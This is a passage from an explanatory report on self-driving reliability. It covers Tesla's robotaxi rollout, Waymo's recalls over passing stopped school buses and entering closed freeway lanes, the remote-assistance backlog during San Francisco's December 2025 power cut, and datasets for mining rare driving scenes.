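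Tesla trains a single end-to-end model on the data and hopes that, with enough driving, it will learn behavior that carries over to situations nobody listed. The company says its AI can "interpret & adapt to unexpected scenarios in real-time". Karpathy, who no longer works there, still considers this approach more scalable than Waymo's, which relies on more sensors per car. If it works, Tesla could offer driverless service over a wide area with relatively cheap cars, and Waymo's lead might not last.

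The usual argument for cameras alone is that humans drive by sight. Tesla has also said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates glare. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the feature or which cars had it. The comparison with humans also overlooks that people can tell when they can't see. A driver dazzled by the sun slows down or lowers the visor. The nine crashes mainly concern the lack of this ability, which better cameras supply only indirectly.

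Critics also object to how little Tesla discloses. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on further federal records with redactions. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell whether the software stopped the stationary cars for no reason, stopped them because a driver had become unresponsive, or wasn't involved. Waymo, by contrast, publishes enough for outsiders to dispute its figures.

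### Taking the driver out

Tesla launched a small robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. Musk said that summer that the service would reach half the US population by the end of the year, but it fell far short. By July 2026 Tesla was offering rides without a monitor in six metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In the San Francisco Bay Area it still used a safety driver, according to EVwire (2026), and it was preparing to open in Phoenix and Las Vegas. The Standard noted that Tesla often limited the service to outlying areas.

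On an earnings call that month, Tesla's executives said reliability was the key to expansion, according to StatementDog's summary (2026). Tesla now needed the later nines of reliability to expand its robotaxi service. It had not reached them on Musk's schedule, even with six billion miles of supervised driving, which suggests that the quantity of data was not its main constraint.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency put the number of Cybercabs at 1,000. A month later it gave the same estimate for Tesla's 2026 Cybercab and Model Y robotaxis together, so the figure is probably a placeholder and only a rough guide to the fleet's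 size.

The 2.5 million paid miles are about a hundredth of Waymo's driverless total, and many of them probably had a human at the wheel, since Tesla had driven more than a million supervised miles in the Bay Area by October 2025. A record this short shows almost nothing about deaths or rare situations.

Removing the driver also changes what Tesla has to fix. In its visibility investigation, NHTSA is examining whether FSD warns the driver in time, but a robotaxi blinded by the sun has nobody to warn and must slow down or stop safely by itself. Tesla is now responsible for mistakes that a supervising owner might have quietly corrected. In September someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and sent three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The agency opened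 a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition.

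## School buses and freeway work zones: Waymo's repeated fixes, 2025–2026

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars mishandled stopped school buses and freeway work zones, then did so again after Waymo changed its software. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is folded in. Buses make these stops every school day, on schedules anyone could look up. Freeway work zones are less regular, but highway agencies plan many of them in advance and mark them with signs and cones.

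### Passing stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation that October, the car stopped at first, then went round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. It then drove down the whole of the other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA knew of only this incident, from a media report, but Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week and the agency thought it very likely that there had been others.

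Austin's school district could count the illegal passes because its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. In late 2025 the district wrote that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report. In one case, according to the district's letter as quoted by Government Technology, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. The district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons.

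Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves. Its cars have features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Using those predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

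So the cars generally recognised the bus and stopped, but then set off again too early. The features that keep them from blocking other vehicles were older than the August release and, according to Waymo, had not caused this behaviour before. San Francisco's complaints about Cruise showed why such features are needed. Koopman, Kane and Black's warning that a repair can introduce a new fault evidently also applies to improvements.

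Test driving could easily have missed the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Not every illegal pass of a school bus leads to a citation, so the cars must have made more of them, but a new release could still have driven 100,000 test miles without making one.

Waymo's monitoring detected a car illegally passing a stopped school bus on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule, and all its driverless cars had it by 17 November. On 10 December Waymo filed a software recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which it had already updated. The company said its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers and that it would not suspend service around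 schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### The passes that continued

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

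The November update could not have prevented this pass, because the car had stopped and the agent made the immediate error. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was stopped. The Waymo was behaving better than the traffic around it until the agent gave it the wrong answer. But even if it is right to ask, a car that needs a person to tell it whether a school bus is loading cannot yet fully handle school buses.

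The district reported another pass two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January. At least ten came after Waymo said it had updated the software, although some of these may involve cars that had not yet received the update, which took 12 days to install across the fleet. The safety board later added a pass on 25 March to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

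Among other districts, Atlanta's schools reported that Waymo vehicles had passed school buses six times (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), while the Los Angeles district had no documented violations (Education Week, 2026).

The Austin district also tried to help by holding a session where Waymo could collect training data on the district's buses, but the cars kept passing them. Koopman cites Wired's 29 March 2026 report on the session as evidence that training on a known edge case may not fix it. This is the clearest example available, but it is only one session, and the cars might have passed more buses without it.

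In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of the recall, covering 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). NHTSA has not published the total (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*), so the district's count of 24 remains the most recent complete figure for Austin.

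The fact that most of the passes came after the update may be less bad than it sounds, because the period after the update was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and the review opened almost a year after the update. Even if the number of passes per school week had fallen by two-thirds, most of the total could still have come after the update.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. If the passes really did stop in March, most of the passes NHTSA counted must have happened in the four and a half months after the update, so the weekly number can't have fallen by much more than half over the winter, when Waymo was describing the problem as fixed.

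Outsiders can't easily judge whether Waymo's cars are better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo's 24 can't be compared directly with that total because its cars are a tiny part of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison would use passes per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives neither the human rate nor Waymo's.

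The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from January 2026.

### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Within a year, it had taken its cars off freeways twice.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | How Waymo responded |
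|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned work zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it dealt with closures |
| 18 May | Seven entries into closed lanes in the Bay Area, between the cones | Suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, and resumed from 25 June with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Issued an update on 6 November |
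| 9 November | Three entries into a closure on Highway 101 | Paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars |

The April and May incidents began differently, though they looked similar from outside. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that in Phoenix the cars did not recognise the signs closing the ramps. In the Bay Area they left an open lane and drove between cones into the closed lane next to it. Waymo said the software may have either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the work zone. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge.

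Waymo's June remedy changed both its software and its operations. According to the amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July, the new software was better at recognising work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in work zones. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the software by 29 June. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered a work zone.

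This fix was much more thorough than adding a few training examples. It addressed both of the possible causes Waymo had given for the May incidents and added a safeguard in case a car entered a work zone anyway. Even so, cars began entering work zones again in the autumn.

Waymo issued a further update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three of its cars drove into a coned-off construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

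The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing all the traffic, which is called a traffic break. The Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Patrol cars holding back traffic can look much like ordinary slow cars, which are usually fine to overtake.

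California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, for both testing and rides. A department spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the "recurring incursions" into active work zones were an imminent hazard and had come after corrective actions in response to the May incidents. The department did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets, which was sensible because the evidence was about freeways. The penalty was much narrower than the one Cruise received in 2023.

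Waymo paused freeway rides in the rest of the country the following week. On 19 November it filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 cars, including some with the newer sixth generation of its driving system. The June recall covered only the fifth, so the problem affects both generations. Waymo is keeping all of these cars off freeways while it works on a remedy, which it had not finalized as of the end of November.

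The other recall concerns police and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating its cars to address this problem on 6 November.

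### Why known situations kept causing trouble

The December 2025 and June 2026 filings both describe a conflict between two reasonable aims. Near the school buses, Waymo's vehicles prioritized not blocking another vehicle over staying stopped. In the Bay Area work zones, they entered closed lanes at least some of the time because they prioritized avoiding another hazard.

Suppose a truck starts merging into a Waymo's lane, and the lane on the other side is closed off by cones with a gap wide enough for a car. Moving over would normally be a good way to avoid the truck, but here it could take the car towards workers on foot. If engineers make the software more reluctant to cross a line of cones, the car will enter fewer work zones, but it may brake hard in front of traffic when it could safely have used an empty lane. Uber's engineers faced a similar choice over when to brake. More examples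 of cones won't settle how much risk the car should accept to stay out of the closed lane.

Maps probably add to the difficulty, although neither of the work-zone filings mentions them. Waymo's cars use detailed maps made in advance, and a temporary closure makes the map wrong about whether a lane is open, even though the lane still has its painted lines and leads where the map shows. Waymo can correct for this if it knows about a closure beforehand, which is presumably the purpose of its new procedures for planned work zones. Those procedures help less if a crew starts early, moves the cones or closes a lane in an emergency.

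The meaning of a sign or cone on the approach to a work zone also depends on what came before it. A driver may pass a warning of road work, then a sign that the right lane is closed, then a row of cones that narrows the lane. Someone who saw only the last few cones could mistake them for the edge of the road or for something left behind. Koopman gives the example of a remote assistant watching live video who doesn't know that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier. Software that reacts to each scene separately would also fail to take the earlier sign into account.

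The recall over hand signals fits this explanation. An officer's signal to stop still applies when a truck passes between the officer and the car. Uber's software in Tempe discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it relabelled her, and Waymo's software may have discarded the officer's instruction in a similar way. Waymo has not published enough detail to confirm this.

A "known" situation can also contain many variations. Koopman points out that a car should stay stopped when someone holds out a stop sign, but should ignore the sign when the person holds it loosely at their side. Similarly, it should obey a school bus's stop sign only when the sign is extended. The Atlanta car approached its bus from a side street, while the January car in Austin was on the opposite side of a multi-lane road. A school district will rightly count both as illegal passes, but an engineer may need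 a separate fix for each.

Koopman speculates about another reason retraining might fail. An end-to-end model is a single learned network, so the behavior of driving past a bus may not be stored in any one place where an engineer could correct it. The engineer has to change the training data and hope that the new examples outweigh whatever caused the behavior, without making other behavior worse. Koopman suspects that such models make sophisticated driving easier to produce but bad behavior harder to remove.

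This is plausible, but Waymo's published evidence for it is weak. Waymo has explained only one school-bus fault in detail. Its engineers traced that fault to an interaction between two identifiable parts of the software, the prediction method and the features for priority vehicles. They found it within weeks and changed which aim took precedence, so it sounds like an ordinary software fault. The January pass also has a different explanation, because the remote agent gave the wrong answer. The best evidence for Koopman's view would come from the other passes after the update, but neither Waymo nor the safety board has published their causes.

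Koopman's complaint about how Waymo manages its fixes is easier to support. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argues that for flooded roads, school buses and work zones alike, Waymo made a quick fix, had further incidents and eventually filed a recall. The flooded-road recall, in May 2026, covered about 3,800 cars. He thinks a company that put safety first would have begun a serious investigation after the first work-zone entry, on 11 April. Waymo's field safety committee began meeting about the Phoenix entries on 20 April, the day after five more occurred.

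Waymo may have been examining the first entry before that meeting, as Koopman acknowledges. His timeline is also a little unfair in saying that the company had no remedy when it published the June recall, since the July filing shows that Waymo had started updating cars the day before. But his broader criticism holds up, because after the Phoenix incidents Waymo improved its response to closures and then relaxed its freeway restrictions, and within a month seven cars entered closed lanes in a different way.

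### Waymo's defence

Waymo has reported no collisions or injuries from any of the work-zone entries or from the school-bus passes covered by the December recall. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the Austin incidents had involved no collisions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He was confident that the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers are. In November the company called its latest recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it takes on more complex roads.

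A Waymo passing a bus is probably less dangerous than a driver who passes one while looking at a phone. According to the recall filing, the car's sensors and collision avoidance were still working. In the first pass that Waymo identified, the car had slowed to 5 mph. But the law requires everyone to stop because a child can run out from in front of a bus too late for anyone to react, and better sensors only partly solve that problem. In January a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Both federal agencies are investigating, and the reports don't connect the crash to a school bus.

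The two recalls list 24 entries into work zones, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, and none led to a collision. That record is only partly reassuring because, by the arithmetic Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths, it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in as many as 12% of entries. The uncertainty is greater still because the entries were not independent. Five happened on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November, so the cars may have been repeating the same mistake at the same closure. If a crew had been just inside the cones, several cars might have driven towards it.

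Waymo also points to its low rate of injury crashes on city streets. That rate doesn't count illegal passes of school buses in which nobody is hit. The low rate is a good reason to let the cars keep driving on those streets, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether they should drive on freeways.

California will lift its restriction when Waymo demonstrates that its corrective action has worked. A period without incidents would not be enough to show this. Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and the November recall lists no entries before 1 October, then eight in just over five weeks.

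## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 and the role of remote staff

School buses and closed lanes caused problems for a few of Waymo's cars at a time, but on Saturday 20 December 2025 hundreds of them encountered dark traffic lights after a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed the cars to handle dark lights. Many were still held up because, as a precaution, they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and by evening the staff couldn't keep up with the requests.

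### What happened on 20 December

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests to remote staff early on, out of caution, and the requests had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

In January, Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests to remote staff for confirmation rose well above normal, and replies slowed. A car that has asked for confirmation waits for an answer, so some cars stood at dark intersections. It was also about sunset, which may have made the intersections harder to interpret, though Waymo does not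 mention this. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most of the city the next day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other 60 or so cases, people had to collect the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure seems to be the number of stops.

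Waymo points out that ordinary traffic, not dark signals, caused some of these stops. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would not have involved a two-minute wait. The cars handled most crossings, but a few hundred long stops are enough to cause serious trouble in a city already gridlocked.

San Francisco's transport agency presented the city's evidence in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments. The agency counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

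Three of the incidents held up emergency crews. At 2:20 p.m. the first firefighters to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo so that other crews could get in. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo blocked its route. Another Waymo blocked Grant Avenue while firefighters responded to a nearby fire. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about that car at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

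Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had the same problem in June 2025, when they made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting effective help, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets immediately. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and cars returning to a depot presumably had to cross more dark intersections. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

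SFMTA accepts that it can't cleanly separate the disruption Waymo caused from the traffic jams the power cut would have caused anyway. That uncertainty matters less for the ambulance, which had a Waymo in front of it. The substation incident fits badly with Waymo's statement that its cars had no notable trouble before about 5 p.m., although a car can block a fire crew for reasons unrelated to traffic lights.

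The utilities commission asked Waymo for the figures but does not appear to have published findings of its own. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed in September in the same proceeding, covers topics such as exemptions, permits and airports. Waymo had at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential. To plan for the next emergency, the city has asked the commission to make the location and length of such stops public.

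### When the whole fleet needs help at once

Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help a day. That is 1,000 minutes of work in a 1,440-minute day, so on average less than one person is busy. If the requests arrive at random, a team of five will all be busy at once less than 0.1% of the time. A manager looking at a year of these records might well think five people were too many.

If the lights fail and the same 1,000 cars all ask for help within ten minutes, there are still 1,000 minutes of work, but doing it in ten minutes takes 100 people. A team of 70 would keep the last car waiting for about four minutes. The team of five would need more than three hours to clear the queue.

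The calculation for the team of five assumes that requests are independent, meaning that one car needing help doesn't make another more likely to need it. A power cut breaks this assumption because all the cars run the same software and meet dark signals at the same time. Human drivers meet dark signals too, but they each decide when to go instead of waiting in a shared queue for help.

Averages can hide this risk completely. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 1,000 cars, each with a one in 1,000 chance of getting stranded on any given day. If the cars fail independently, about one gets stranded each day, and a tow truck can deal with it. If they always fail together, none get stranded on most days, but all 1,000 do about once every three years. The rate per car is the same in both cases, but in the second case the fleet would probably get through its first year without a stranded car. Waymo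 sets target rates for stranded cars before each release, but a rate alone doesn't show whether cars tend to fail together.

The December figures suggest that the number of dark signals was only part of the problem. Even if all 7,000 crossings took place in the six hours before Waymo suspended service, and each took a full minute of staff time, the work would have occupied about 20 people on average. Waymo had about 70 people on duty worldwide by February. So the requests must have come in large bursts, taken much longer than a minute, or come from many cars with other problems, unless far fewer staff were on duty in December or the queue was badly managed. Waymo has not published the number of requests, which would help show which of these explanations is right.

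In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspected a problem with how Waymo queued requests to its remote staff. He had seen other companies in the industry with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Photographs from that Saturday also showed Waymos blocking other Waymos. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. Smith was speculating, and wrote most of the piece before Waymo had explained the backlog, but his explanation is consistent with Waymo's later decision to introduce a form of triage.

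### What remote staff may do

Waymo's remote staff don't watch the cars continuously. When a car needs help, it sends a request to whoever is free and qualified to answer it. The task may be as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. In the most complex cases, according to Waymo (2024), a staff member proposes a path, which the car evaluates and may reject. In one of the company's examples, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride across it.

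In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the work of their remote staff. The replies included letters from Waymo, Tesla and Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks.

| Company | What remote staff may do | What the company disclosed about staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | About 70 on duty for more than 3,000 cars, half of its agents in the US and half in the Philippines |
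| Tesla | Change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Centres in Austin and Palo Alto, no number |
| Aurora | Give information and advice only | Centres in Texas and Pittsburgh, no number |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | One centre in Las Vegas, no number |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | A "relatively small number" in Ann Arbor, Michigan |
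| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Centres in the US, no number |

Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. It lets specially trained staff in the US prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph. As of February, the company had never used the tool outside training.

Waymo's figure works out at about one person for every 43 cars. That ratio means little without knowing how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose this. Waymo did say that requests per mile have fallen substantially and that its cars resolve the vast majority of these requests themselves before anyone answers. Motional said that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved getting round unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests progress on one type of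 problem, although a falling share doesn't prove that the total number of sessions has fallen.

Markey's office was particularly worried about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. It also objected to their slower connection. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for those in the US. The licence is a reasonable concern, since traffic rules differ between countries. But an extra tenth of a second made no difference in December, when cars were waiting for minutes because no staff were free. Waymo's product manager Chinmay Jain told the city's supervisors that the staff's location had played no part in the problem, and he seems to be right.

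### Four conditions for remote help to work

Koopman thinks any robotaxi service without very tight operating limits needs remote assistance, and he expects this to remain true for a long time. He argues that the safety of remote assistance depends on getting four things right.

A car has to detect when it needs help from remote staff. In December the cars requested help, arguably too often, since Waymo says they sometimes send a request even when they could confidently proceed. If cars requested help less readily, the queue of requests would be shorter, but the cars would also act on more of their incorrect judgments.

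Remote staff have to understand the scene before they can answer, and a live picture may not be enough. If someone is lying in the road, it doesn't show whether they tripped or a car hit them, so the helper may need to look at what happened earlier. Koopman thinks this could take tens of seconds or longer. Waymo's average reply takes seconds, which is long enough to check a traffic light but too short to work out how an accident happened.

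The helper also needs enough time and authority to solve the problem. This is the condition that failed most clearly in the power cut. Remote staff sometimes lacked authority as well. The fire department's deputy chief of operations, Patrick Rabbitt, told supervisors that remote staff can't always move a stalled car, so firefighters have to. In the 2023 Cruise crash, staff connected within seconds, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

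Finally, the system needs a way to limit the harm from a helper's mistakes. If a car can't tell whether a light is red and the helper wrongly answers that it is green, the car is unlikely to discover the error before it enters the intersection. In Austin in January 2026, a helper's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus. Training and monitoring can reduce such errors, and a company could require a second opinion on the most dangerous questions, though that would need more staff during a surge.

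### Optional advice or part of the safety system

Waymo describes remote assistance as advice to a car that does all the driving, can reject a suggestion, and doesn't rely on staff to avoid a collision. Waymo (2025) also cites an audit in which the testing company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's recommended practice. Waymo published this the month before the power cut, so following the recommended practice evidently didn't ensure that the company could cope with a surge.

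In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He argues that companies that call this a mere hint are avoiding responsibility for a job that affects safety.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Waymo is right that its staff don't steer, and a car that brakes for a cyclist on its own is much safer than one that depends on a remote driver. But a car that can reject an answer from staff may still need one. Waymo told the utilities commission that its cars wait at an intersection until staff deal with their request, so those cars needed a reply even if they could ignore it. The ability to reject bad advice is also least useful when the car lacks the information to recognise it as bad, which is often why it requested help.

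A better test is whether the vehicle stays safe when nobody answers. Aurora says it has a safety requirement that its truck remain safe without a reply, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Smith makes a similar point about the SAE levels. He thinks a car that waits for help by pausing in a live lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3, where the automation drives but a person must be ready to take over. That label may be harsh for a car that rarely does this. But Koopman has the better case on the narrower question of whether remote assistance is part of the safety system, because delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes is a safety failure even if the car hits nothing.

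A larger disaster, such as an earthquake, might cut the phone networks as well as the power. No number of remote staff would help then, and the cars would need to get out of the way by themselves.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would need to request help less often. This is a better fix than simply making the cars less cautious, because a single dark signal is ambiguous, while information that the whole district has lost power is a good reason to treat the signal as a four-way stop.

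At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, without giving numbers. It said it had trained its hotline staff further and begun sorting problems by priority. City departments wanted Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, but the company would not commit to this. A state law required companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds from July 2026.

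These changes addressed blackouts more than the general problem of many cars getting stuck together. Waymos contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked the state for tougher rules on major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

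Five days later, Waymo stopped all service in the city at 4 a.m., ahead of more storms, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo lost the fares but kept its cars out of the floods. Stopping service in advance seems a sensible way to handle a forecast storm, but it would not have prevented the first stoppages on 20 December, because nobody had forecast the substation fire.

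## Using general AI models and simulation to handle rare driving scenes

Stopping the cars before a storm avoids the risk but doesn't make them better at driving in storms. To improve their driving, a company can collect rare scenes and train on them. It can also use a more capable general AI model, which may handle unfamiliar scenes much as a person would. If such models work well enough, long-tail robustness will come largely from general progress in AI.

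Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, list both approaches among three possible remedies; the third is to make dangerous situations less frequent, for instance through defensive driving. In favour of general ability, they point out that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. A learner driver also has sixteen or more years of experience living among cars, dogs and small children, and broad pretraining would have to substitute for that experience.

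### Why ordinary driving teaches so little about danger

Liu and Feng use the term "curse of rarity" to mean that dangerous events are so rare, and the driving environment has so many variables, that most driving data contain very little information about these events. The problem gets worse as a car gets safer, because it has fewer dangerous events to learn from.

Their mathematics concerns the noise in training. A neural network learns from a batch of examples by averaging the adjustments that each one suggests for its weights. Let ρ be the share of examples that are safety-critical, and suppose that the adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out on average. Engineers could then set all the ordinary adjustments to zero and still get the right average. If ordinary and critical adjustments are also about the same size, then

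variance with all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with only the critical ones.

When one example in a million is critical, including the ordinary ones makes the variance at least a million times larger and the typical error a thousand times larger. Mobileye's argument about learning from driving data involves similar noise.

Removing the noise doesn't add rare events, since a million examples still include only one critical one. The assumption that ordinary examples teach nothing is also reasonable for a program learning to provoke crashes, but less so for a car, which has to learn ordinary driving too. Liu and Feng reply that the assumption need not hold exactly.

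Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the paper, that crashes alone may not be enough as critical examples for training. The data should also include near misses, where the car avoided a crash, so that the network can learn what works as well as what fails.

### Finding rare scenes in driving logs

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for rare scenes. Software sorted the logs into eleven categories, such as construction, cut-ins and debris, using rules about the objects and movements already labelled in the data, with help from AI models that handle both images and text. It kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then reviewed the result and kept about 30% of it, or 0.03% of the original distance. The public dataset produced by this kind of search has 4,021 segments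 of 20 seconds, each with views from eight cameras.

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a general AI model a bigger part in the search. They cut logs from the robotaxi company Motional into 30-second clips and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10. Clips rated 5 or above went to human experts, who confirmed about 82% of them as valid long-tail scenes. An unusual object counted only if it changed what the car did, so a person in a dinosaur costume would count in the road but probably not on the pavement. The finished dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from four US cities.

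Both searches can find only scenes that the rules or the model recognise as unusual. If a model mistakes a strange scene for an ordinary one, the search misses that clip, and the missed clips may be the ones engineers most need.

The scenes are also less rare than they sound. They make up 0.03% of the distance, or about one mile in 3,000, while human drivers have a reported crash about every half a million miles. A car that failed in all of these scenes and handled everything else would have between three and four nines of reliability. The dataset is therefore useful for the more common part of the tail, but of little use for hazards that arise once in 100 million miles.

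### Concentrating tests on dangerous moments

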